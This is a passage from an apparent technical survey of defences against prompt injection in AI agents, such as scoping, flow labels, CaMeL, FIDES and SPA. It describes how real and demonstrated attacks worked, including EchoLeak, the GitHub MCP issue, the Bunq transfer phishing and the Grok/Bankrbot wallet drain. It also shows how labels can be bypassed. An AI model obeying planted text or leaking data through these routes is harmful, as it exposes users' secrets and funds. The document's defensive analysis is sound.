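Card-style scoping would have included the mailbox, partly because a company's mail is confidential and so belongs in the protected environment. An assessor could have included it for that reason alone, without considering messages from strangers. An assessor who asked what a stranger could achieve by writing to the mailbox would have found the route to the files, and would then have had to judge the safeguards. The link filter and the list of approved addresses look like the kind of fixed control that the stopping rule accepts. A tester would have had to think of the Teams relay to discover that they didn't work.

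Label tracking would have blocked the final step without detecting that the email was an attack. Once Copilot has read internal files, its context and its answer are both labelled secret, and loading an image from an outside address would send secret data to a public place. This works only if the tracker counts loading an image as sending data and accounts for the Teams service forwarding requests. Treating Teams as an internal destination that may receive secrets would repeat the mistake in the list of approved addresses. Honest users would lose little, only outside images in answers about internal matters.

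Reddy and Gujral suggest a stricter rule: Copilot should draw on outside material only if the user explicitly asks for it. They argue that this would stop EchoLeak by design. That seems right when the user asks about an internal project. But an employee who asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the contract again puts the email and the contract in the same context.

### A bug report on GitHub

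GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub also runs a server that gives agents tools for working with an owner's repositories. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools.

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers placed instructions in an issue on a public repository and then, acting as the repository's owner, asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the owner's private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

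This was also a demonstration, using repositories created for it. The application asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users set it to always allow the calls.

Every tool had worked as its makers intended, so there was no single fix. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server, and recommended a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would check tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. This should catch a leaked key, but would presumably miss other private information, such as a salary.

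Scoping is more informative here than it was for Copilot. GitHub's own permissions separate public and private repositories, and a stranger who files an issue cannot open anything private, so an assessor who mapped only GitHub would leave the public repository out of scope. But the agent creates a route from the public repository to the private ones, so an assessor who includes it on the map would keep the public repository in scope until somebody verifies that the route is blocked. This depends on the assessor knowing about the agent, which a developer may have installed on a laptop without telling anyone.

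Label tracking would have blocked the pull request because the context held private data and the destination was public. It is also less restrictive than the one-repository rule. Its secrecy rules allow an agent to read two public repositories or copy a public fix into a private project, both of which the one-repository rule forbids. A developer who wanted to publish part of a private project would need that part declassified.

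An attacker could also write an issue that gets the agent to sabotage the public repository's code. Neither the secrecy labels nor the one-repository rule would stop this, because no secret leaves and the agent touches only one repository. Integrity labels would block the change if the policy allowed only trusted edits to the code, but then the agent could not fix bugs that strangers report, which is a large part of what a developer wants it for.

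### Tokens stolen from Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, using OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service use another without the account holder's password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

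This was a real attack, and it involved no prompt injection. The intruder used Drift's existing access to steal records of customers' accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. The theft at first seemed to affect only Salesforce, but by 28 August Google had found that the intruder had also read email in a few Google accounts connected to Drift. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

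Scoping clearly includes Drift, because it connected directly to the customer records. Even someone who counted only direct connections and knew nothing about language models would have included it. The case resembles the Target breach, which also began with a supplier's access.

Being in scope would not have stopped the thief by itself, but following the PCI Council's later advice might have. The Council advises that an AI system's credentials should ideally work only from that system. Some of the thief's requests came from rented cloud servers and from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Those requests would have failed if Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own machines.

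Label tracking handles this incident badly. A tracker inside the chat agent would have had nothing to check, since the intruder did not go through the agent. A tracker inside Salesforce would have recorded that Drift, which was authorised to read customer records, was reading them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. A label can record who may receive the data, but the system needs another way to verify who is requesting it.

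### A two-cent bank transfer

Bunq is a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by Blue41, a company that sells security for AI agents. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asks about recent transactions, the assistant retrieves that description. In the demonstration, the assistant then showed the customer a phishing message posing as a request from the bank to sign in again.

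The message appears in the bank's own app and can mention the customer's real transactions, so it is far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. The harm would come afterwards, when a customer believed the message and handed over login details. Bunq's existing filters missed the description because it looked like normal transaction data. Vissers and Van hamme discussed remedies with the bank, including giving the assistant fewer untrusted fields, restricting outbound links and monitoring for unusual answers. Blue41 and Bunq then confirmed that the fixes Bunq adopted worked.

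Any sensible scope would have included the transaction database, which holds the customers' account data. That wouldn't have helped much, because scoping classifies whole systems and the weakness was in a single field. The bank sets a transaction's date, but anyone who sends a payment, even of two cents, can write its description. An assessor could find the database very well protected without noticing that outsiders can write one of its fields.

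Labels can mark dates and amounts as trusted and descriptions as untrusted. Secrecy labels allow the assistant's final message, because customers may see their own transactions. Integrity labels block it if everything the assistant displays must be trusted, but that rule would also prevent the assistant from ever telling a customer what a payment was for.

A more useful policy would let untrusted text appear as plain text but keep it from influencing links or requests to sign in. That requires knowing which parts of an answer depend on the description, which can't be determined from a single label for the whole context. Withholding the description helps with some tasks, such as adding up last month's spending, which the assistant can do from the amounts alone.

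### The four incidents compared

| Incident | Source system in scope beforehand? | Would labels have blocked the final action? | Where a method fails | Legitimate work blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, if only as a store of confidential mail | Yes, with secrecy labels | Labels fail if the Teams relay counts as internal | Outside images in answers about internal matters |
| GitHub MCP | Yes, if the agent is on the map | Yes, with secrecy labels | Scoping fails if nobody knows about the agent | Publishing part of a private project |
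| Drift | Yes, through a direct connection | No | Labels treat the thief as an authorised reader | None, since labels would not have acted |
| Bunq | Yes, if only as a store of account data | Only with integrity labels | Scoping doesn't separate the description from the other fields | Any answer that uses a description |

Scoping gets all four incidents right, but this is weak evidence for the method, since it includes almost every connected system and will rarely miss one. For EchoLeak and Bunq, it would have listed the source system even without an agent. The value of scoping depends on what the owner does next. Label tracking makes finer distinctions but only works on data that passes through the tracker.

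The attacks also succeeded in all four incidents, so these cases cannot show how often either method would interfere with an agent's work when there was no attack.

### The lethal trifecta

Few developers will draw a scope diagram or build a label tracker before they connect an agent to their email. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers them a short rule. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns against an agent that has all of the following:

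- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal data.

Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The PCI Council's 2026 supplement advises against nearly the same combination.

The rule is a coarse flow policy that forbids S ∧ U ∧ E, where S means that the agent can read secrets, U that it can read untrusted content, and E that it can send data out. In terms of combined labels, an agent whose context could become "secret, untrusted" must not be able to send data out.

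This is more lenient than Denning's lattice rule because it lets an agent that reads only trusted material send secrets out, presumably because the user asked it to. It is also stricter, because it depends on what an agent could read rather than what it has read, so an agent with a mailbox tool counts as exposed even if the mailbox is empty.

The condition about external communication is the hardest to check. Willison counts loading an image, calling another service, and showing a link that the user might click. He notes that vendors usually repair leaks by blocking the route the attacker used to send data out. Repeated leaks from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, suggest why such repairs may not last. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how Noma Security showed in September 2025 that text submitted through a public form could make Agentforce leak sales contacts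 through an image address. Salesforce restricted links to untrusted sites, but by April 2026 researchers had made Agentforce leak such data by email, again starting from a public form, as Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports. In September, Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reported another Agentforce leak, SalesBleed, in which the instructions stayed in a customer record until an employee asked the agent to process it.

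An agent can leak private data through the links it chooses to follow, even if none of the addresses contains that data. Anthropic's assistant Claude had a tool for opening web pages that rejected addresses the model had made up, which stopped attackers from getting it to write private data into an address. But it could follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had built a site with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out private details by choosing links. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic removed the ability to follow such links.

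This is an implicit flow, like the one in the five-line program that revealed a customer's fraud flag. Claude never copied the name into an address, but its choice of address depended on the name. A tracker that followed only copied data would have missed this flow, while one that applied a single label to the whole context would have caught it.

The alternative to removing one of the three conditions is to make models resist the planted text. Models have become much better at this since Invariant Labs tested Claude 4 Opus in May 2025. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in its programming tool, Claude Code. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

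### The Agents Rule of Two

Willison's rule addresses data theft, but an attacker may want something else, such as a fraudulent refund from the online shop. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests to prevent data theft, but OpenAI warns that planted text can still change how ChatGPT behaves.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

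- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without starting a new session (one with a fresh context), the agent is not allowed to work autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Because B and C are worded more widely, Meta's rule covers refunds. The shop's agent reads a stranger's complaint (A), has access to the refund service (B) and pays money out (C), so it needs supervision. As a flow policy, the rule stops an unsupervised session with untrusted input and sensitive access from changing anything or sending anything out. This adds a rough integrity rule to Willison's rule about secrets.

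Meta also allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session. It might browse the web with no private data (A and C), then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems (A and B). The web pages are still in its context, so the switch can go only one way, much as a label in a running program can only rise.

| Case | Does it have the lethal trifecta? | Does it break the Rule of Two? |
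|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, if loading an image counts as communicating | Yes, on the same condition |
| GitHub MCP | Yes | Yes |
| Drift | Irrelevant, because the thief bypassed the agent | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
| Bunq | Only if the assistant can show links or send data out | Not if it can only display text |
| Fraudulent refund, no outgoing email | No | Yes, unless someone supervises it |

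Both rules would have given useful warning of the EchoLeak and GitHub incidents. In the Drift incident, the only property worth removing was access to private data, since a token that opened fewer records would have been less useful to a thief.

The bunq case is awkward because an assistant that only displays text to its own user satisfies both rules, yet it could tell a customer to telephone a fraudster. Meta's rule does not try to prevent the less serious results of prompt injection, and Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answers among them. This exclusion is reasonable for many products but hard to accept in a banking app.

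Willison objects on different grounds, arguing in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrustworthy input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads strangers' issues and edits code, but can access only a public repository, has just A and C. If an issue misled the agent into damaging the code, the damage could reach everyone who uses the project. Meta does describe its rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

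Attackers have started to target payments directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In a May 2026 theft, two agents together did what Meta's rule would prevent one agent from doing alone. The agents were Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, a bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to public posts. Bankrbot's service had given Grok a wallet, and according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, anyone who could get Grok's X account to post the right words controlled the wallet.

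The attacker posted a message in Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok reportedly replied with a plain English translation that mentioned Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a command. Bankrbot transferred 3 billion tokens, which OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) estimates were worth $150,000 to $200,000. Bankrbot's founder said that about 80% of the money later came back.

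Nobody stole private data, so the lethal trifecta does not apply. The Rule of Two would catch the theft if applied to the two bots as one system, but each bot could pass on its own. Grok read strangers' posts (A) and published replies (C). Bankrbot had a wallet (B) and could move money (C), and a developer who trusted Grok's account would not have counted its posts as untrustworthy input (A).

Under information-flow control, Grok's reply would have inherited the label "untrusted" because it was a translation of a stranger's post, and a wallet that accepted only trusted commands would have rejected it. But Grok's public replies are mostly answers to strangers, so such a wallet would have accepted almost no commands from Grok.

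## Agent designs that enforce flow labels

Putting one label on an agent's whole context stops many attacks, but it would also stop the shop's support agent from paying refunds once it had opened a customer's email. Since 2025, researchers have built agents that avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Newer designs are usually compared with two of these, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft.

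### Planning before reading

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. An isolated model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Software stores the isolated model's answer under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The planning model can have the software display the answer but doesn't see it.

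In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the proposal had a flaw. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model chooses the right steps, but the isolated model has to find the address. Anyone who can edit the notes can plant an instruction that makes the isolated model return a different address. The agent then carries out the steps as planned and sends the document to the attacker.

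Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL. Their design also tracks the values that pass between the steps:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It sees nothing that the tools will later return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
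3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the isolated model, which must answer in a given format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value that the program computes from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

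Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags "capabilities." The tags stay attached to data and limit where it can go, whereas Hardy's capabilities let a program write to a file.

The design also helps with privacy. The company that runs the planning model receives the user's request but not the emails or files, and a smaller isolated model could run on the user's computer. If the shop's refund service returned card numbers, that company would not receive them.

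### A refund request in CaMeL

Suppose the shop rebuilds its support agent this way, and an employee types, "Refund the order named in the latest email and tell the customer." The email is from a customer whose mug, order 4182, arrived broken. In hidden text meant for any AI system that reads the email, she gives the order number as 7310, which was for a television that arrived intact, and asks for a copy of the shop's customer list.

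The planning model has not seen the email when it writes this program:

```
1  mail  := read_latest_email()
2  order := ask_isolated_model("Which order number?", mail, number)
3  refund(order)
4  reply(mail, "We have refunded your order.")
```

The shop's policy lets the agent read any email, but `refund` accepts an order number only from a trusted source.

| Line | Value | Source | Permitted readers | Result of the check |
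|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | The employee's request | Employee, trusted | Anyone | None needed |
| 1 | `mail` | Customer, untrusted | Customer and staff | Allowed |
| 2 | `order`, now 7310 | Customer, untrusted | Customer and staff | Allowed, because the isolated model cannot act |
| 3 | The refund request | Customer, untrusted | Customer and staff | Blocked |
| 4 | The reply | Employee, trusted | Anyone | Not reached |

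The request for the customer list has no effect, because the program has no step that opens the customer records and the isolated model cannot add one. The false order number, 7310, gets as far as line 3. It passes the format check because it is a real order number, but the interpreter stops it because it came from the email.

The interpreter would also block the correct number, 4182, because a tag records only where a number came from, not whether it is right. CaMeL can then prompt the employee to approve the refund, which helps only if the employee checks the order against the complaint. Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations, because people asked to approve too many actions may start approving all of them. Someone also has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date.

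### How FIDES hides untrusted text

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES. It keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses a tool call, sees the result and then chooses the next call, but changes how much of each result the model sees.

Every piece of data has a two-part label: trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a set of permitted readers. When the agent combines data with labels (i₁, R₁) and (i₂, R₂), the result has the label

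(i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

When two pieces of data are combined, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. The context has the same kind of label, which starts as trusted and public.

Before a tool's result enters the context, FIDES checks whether it would raise the context's label. If so, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field. At the bank bunq, for example, the model could see the dates and amounts of payments but not the descriptions, which outsiders write.

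The model can use a variable's name as an argument in a tool call. Just before the call, the software replaces the name with the variable's contents, which keep their own label. A tool call can therefore include an untrusted argument even when the decision to make the call is trusted.

If the model needs a variable's contents, it can read them into its context, which raises the context's label. Or it can send the variable to an isolated model with a question and a required answer type. The software restricts the isolated model's output to that type, stores the answer in a new variable and records the type in the variable's label. A policy may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit of an attacker's influence and so can't hold an instruction as free text could.

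FIDES has two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may take a consequential action only if both the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is a permitted reader of the data.

The permitted-flow policy limits the damage from injection but does not prevent it, because a hijacked agent can send data only to people who were already allowed to read it. Under the trusted-action policy alone, a user can deliberately send data to someone not permitted to read it, but an attacker cannot cause this by planting text.

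### The same request in FIDES

The employee makes the same request, and the same email is waiting.

| Step | What the software does | Label of the new data | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Adds it to the context | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Read the latest email | Stores the text in `mail` | Untrusted; customer and staff | Trusted, public |
| Ask the isolated model for the order number | Stores 7310 in `order` | Untrusted; customer and staff; number | Trusted, public |
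| Call `refund(order)` | Checks the policy | The call is trusted, but the argument is untrusted | Trusted, public |

The request for the customer list reaches the isolated model, which has no tools, but not the planning model. The false order number still reaches the refund service, as in CaMeL.

The trusted-action policy would block the refund there. But Costa and colleagues used a looser version in their experiments for the tools that move money. It checks whether the decision to make the call was trusted but ignores the labels of the arguments, so it would allow the shop to refund the television.

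The looser policy makes FIDES more useful, because many legitimate tasks take an amount or a name from a file. It also brings back the flaw in Willison's original proposal, since an attacker who cannot change the agent's steps can still change the values those steps use.

### Tasks that depend on what the text says

Costa and colleagues classify tasks by how much the agent has to learn from the data it handles:

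- In a data-independent task, the same tool calls work whatever the data contains. If an employee asks the shop's agent to forward the latest email to a manager, the agent can do so without looking inside the email.
- Some data-independent tasks still need a model to read the data. To send the manager a summary, the agent makes the same calls every time, but the isolated model has to write the summary.
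- In a data-dependent task, the right tool calls vary with the data. An example is "Refund the order if the customer says the parcel arrived broken."

For the conditional refund, FIDES can use the isolated model to check whether the email reports a broken parcel, then show the planning model the yes or no while keeping the order number hidden. Anyone can get a "yes" by lying about a parcel, just as they could with a human clerk. CaMeL's planning model can write an `if` statement to do the same, as long as it covers the relevant cases before the agent opens the email.

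Neither approach works well for a request such as "Read this file and do what it says," because the task requires the file's contents to determine the agent's actions, which these designs are meant to prevent.

### AgentDojo and the cost in lost tasks

Most research on these designs uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: a workspace with email and files, a travel agency, a bank and the chat service Slack. To test security, researchers pair the user tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a particular account, and plant the attacker's instructions in the data the agent's tools return. They score whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it does what the attacker wants.

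Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks by hand into their three classes.

| Class of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no reading | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, isolated model reads | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

They tested FIDES against a basic agent that reads every result directly. Both agents tracked labels and ran with the policies on and off. The planted instructions used AgentDojo's "Tool Knowledge" attack, in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The table shows the share of tasks solved without an attack, averaged with equal weight over the four settings, and the number of successful injections.

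| Agent | Policies | Successful injections, GPT-4o | Tasks solved, GPT-4o | Tasks solved, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The injection counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues believed AgentDojo had scored wrongly. For example, AgentDojo counted an attack as successful when the agent requested a forbidden call, even though the policy had blocked the call.

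Costa and colleagues emphasise that, with the policies on, FIDES solves about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. A company deciding whether to protect an agent would probably care more about the comparison with no protection, where FIDES solves about 34 points fewer with GPT-4o and 23 fewer with o1. Part of the loss occurred because the models, both now well out of date, sometimes confused variable names. A better model still could not complete tasks that the policy forbids, such as reading a file of payment instructions and carrying them out.

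The zeros in the table depend on how Costa and colleagues chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The result is good evidence that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data would not have a list of future attacks to work from.

Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for efficiency. They say queries to the isolated model make the agent slower and use more tokens, but give no figure.

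*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's AgentDojo results as eliminating nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a less favourable later test, which ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Turning the policies on reduced the number of completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. The loss across all four AgentDojo settings may well be smaller, because banking has the largest share of data-dependent tasks. Slack has almost as many, though, and the paper cites a similar result there for TypeGuard, a system that checks agents' programs in the language Haskell. TypeGuard solved 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL solved 7 under the same conditions.

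With the policies on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished. Even with them off, only five of 622 attacks succeeded, because CaMeL writes the program first. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of banking task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program for the user's task.

Two of the five successful attacks came from the same task, in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, and the file's contents determined which tools ran, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose them.

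By these figures, CaMeL's policies stopped the agent from completing almost half the tasks and prevented very few attacks. The figures probably understate the policies' value, because most of the benchmark's attacks try to make an agent do something extra. An attacker who knew the design would do better to change a value, as the customer did with her order number, and labels matter most against attacks like hers. The figures don't measure how well these designs resist attackers who adapt to them.

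### Leaks in the tracking

Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks labels. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so it misses the leak in a program like Fenton's, which copies a secret by skipping an assignment. Inserting an untrusted value into text can also make CaMeL treat the value as trusted.

Another leak comes from the retry loop outside the interpreter. If a program fails, this loop starts another attempt, and it is ordinary Python code that CaMeL does not track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. Leaking one bit is usually tolerable, but repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

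Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers secrets that the agent copies or computes with, but not what someone could infer from which tools the agent called. The proof also excludes timing and the size of network packets. They considered noninterference too restrictive because it would prevent an agent that had read anything secret from calling any tool with a publicly visible effect.

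### A proof for agents that write programs

Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value in the language has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can start a side conversation or clear the current one, so the developer can decide where to keep untrusted text separate.

Because language models are partly random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting states that look the same to an observer, though their secrets differ. Let μ and ν give the probability of each result the observer might see. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop at a failed check. The theorem states that some ω exists, with total probability at most 1, such that

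μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q.

If every run finishes, μ and ν must be equal, and the observer learns nothing about the secrets. Otherwise, the statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average of the two starting states' probabilities of not finishing. If 10% of runs from one state fail to finish and 2% from the other, the distance is at most 6 percentage points.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The interpreter in the proof is the one that runs the agent. The language also has an `endorse` instruction, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that using it cannot weaken the guarantee about secrets.

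They also used the language to build an agent called Randori. It tries out its program on a simulated bank, where every reply is safe, and corrects its mistakes there before running the program on the real one. This lets it retry without CaMeL's leak. On the banking tasks, with labels always enforced, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models.

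Randori did about as well as CaMeL with CaMeL's policies turned off, and twice as well as CaMeL with them on. However, Randori enforces only some of those policies, and with 16 tasks the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Randori's programs can also endorse untrusted data. Without that ability, Randori completed 30 runs instead of 36 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5.

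Both successful attacks exploited an endorsement, which is a decision to trust data. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program had endorsed whatever the file contained, so the labels no longer distinguished a real bill from a false one. The proof does not establish whether an endorsement is justified.

### Agents that remember

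An agent that keeps data between requests must also keep the data's labels. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice in which an attacker has put their own account number. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay yesterday's invoice. If the agent saved the account number without its label, the payment goes to the attacker.

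SPA stores each result with its label and shows the planning model only a description of the result. For each request, the model writes a complete plan, and a checker traces the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. The checker examines both branches of every condition, so it also accounts for assignments that are skipped when the plan runs. If the checker rejects a plan, SPA abandons the request and doesn't let the model revise the plan, because repeated feedback could help the model find an unsafe version that passes.

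Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-5.4-nano. Without label checks, SPA solved 53.0% of tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task on which attacks had succeeded against CaMeL. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded, but SPA solved only 29.0% of tasks. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the checks cut the share of tasks solved from 62.5% to 35.3% and the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.3% to 0.2%. The attacks did not focus on corrupting stored data, so this was a weak test of SPA's memory.

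Most of the lost tasks failed because SPA blocked untrusted data from reaching a tool that required trusted input. FIDES's looser policy left out this check on arguments. The check makes many legitimate tasks fail, but without it an attacker could choose the account number.

Similar problems arise when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems of several agents and tests it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

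### Secrets without an injection

An agent can also leak secrets when nobody has planted an instruction. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that hold private records and deal with outsiders. In one of their attacks, the outsider creates a shared page that mixes real and invented facts about someone and asks the assistant to clean it up. The assistant refuses to delete the real entries, so the outsider can identify them. The assistant leaks the secret without writing anything private because its choice of what to leave alone depends on that secret, much like the skipped assignment in Fenton's program.

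The FlowSeal defence labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something, using software outside the model's context. Against an attack that presents the request as ordinary teamwork, it reduced the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of the private items leaked across all tests. In a trial with live Gmail and Notion services, the clean-up attack leaked 34.7% of items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal.

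FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. This loss is much smaller than in the AgentDojo experiments, probably in part because FlowSeal protects only secrets, so untrusted text can still influence what the agent does. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences. FlowSeal also relies on a language model to decide whether a proposed output reveals a protected record. That model is harder to manipulate because it doesn't see the outsider's conversation, but it can still make mistakes.

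### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Developers can now use FIDES without building it themselves. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes an experimental version, which the company announced in May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

Microsoft's example resembles the GitHub attack by Invariant Labs. An agent reads a public bug report containing a planted instruction to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. If the model follows the instruction, the agent is allowed to open the file, but its context becomes private because the contents are private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment and can ask a person to decide. By default, FIDES also hides the bug report from the main model, which requires an extra call to an isolated model. The check on the comment still works if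 the developer turns this off.

These protections depend on correct labels. In the current release, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If the shop forgot to label its mailbox tool, FIDES would treat a stranger's email like an instruction from an employee. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. This change would match the card standard, which treats every system as in scope until someone has shown otherwise. The stricter default would block more legitimate work at first, but developers would notice the missing labels.

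Even a deliberately chosen label may be wrong. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. SPA's guarantees likewise hold only if whoever set it up wrote the policies correctly.

### Harmful text in an answer

Text can still do harm when its labels are correct. An isolated model has no tools, but a planted instruction can still make it return an empty or false summary, which the agent may pass on to the user. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks tries to make the agent recommend a particular place. Costa and colleagues did not count such attacks as successful injections because they neither changed the agent's actions nor leaked anything.

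The phishing message in bunq's app was an attack of this kind. By default, FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless and does not check them, so it could display such a message. The FIDES paper suggests marking untrusted text on the screen or blocking it. SPA can apply a policy to everything it displays and substitute a marker for any text that fails.

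## Tracing influence through a language model

CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the planning model because it is hard to tell what a piece of text has affected once a model has read it. Giving every output the labels of everything in the context is safe, but the resulting label creep would soon stop the shop's agent from paying refunds. Dropping the labels of passages that don't seem to have affected the output would reduce label creep, but the protection would then depend on how accurately influence can be detected.

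*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., 2026) describes the same dilemma. It adds that checks on single prompts or tool calls are less restrictive but miss information that the model has absorbed and that influences its later actions.

Tracing influence may gain less than the complaint suggests. In prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, Xu, Li and colleagues found in *Sightline* (2026) that only 12–14% of the inputs had no effect on the model's output. For ordinary programs, labelling the output as influenced by every input is therefore right for about seven inputs in eight. An agent late in a long task probably has a larger share of unused text in its context.

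### Influence without copying

The simplest tracker searches the output for text from the source. A language model can pass on influence without leaving such text, as three cases from the shop illustrate:

- A customer writes, "Your manager said yes to my money back." The agent's note to a colleague reads, "Refund authorised by management." The wording has changed, but the false claim has got through.
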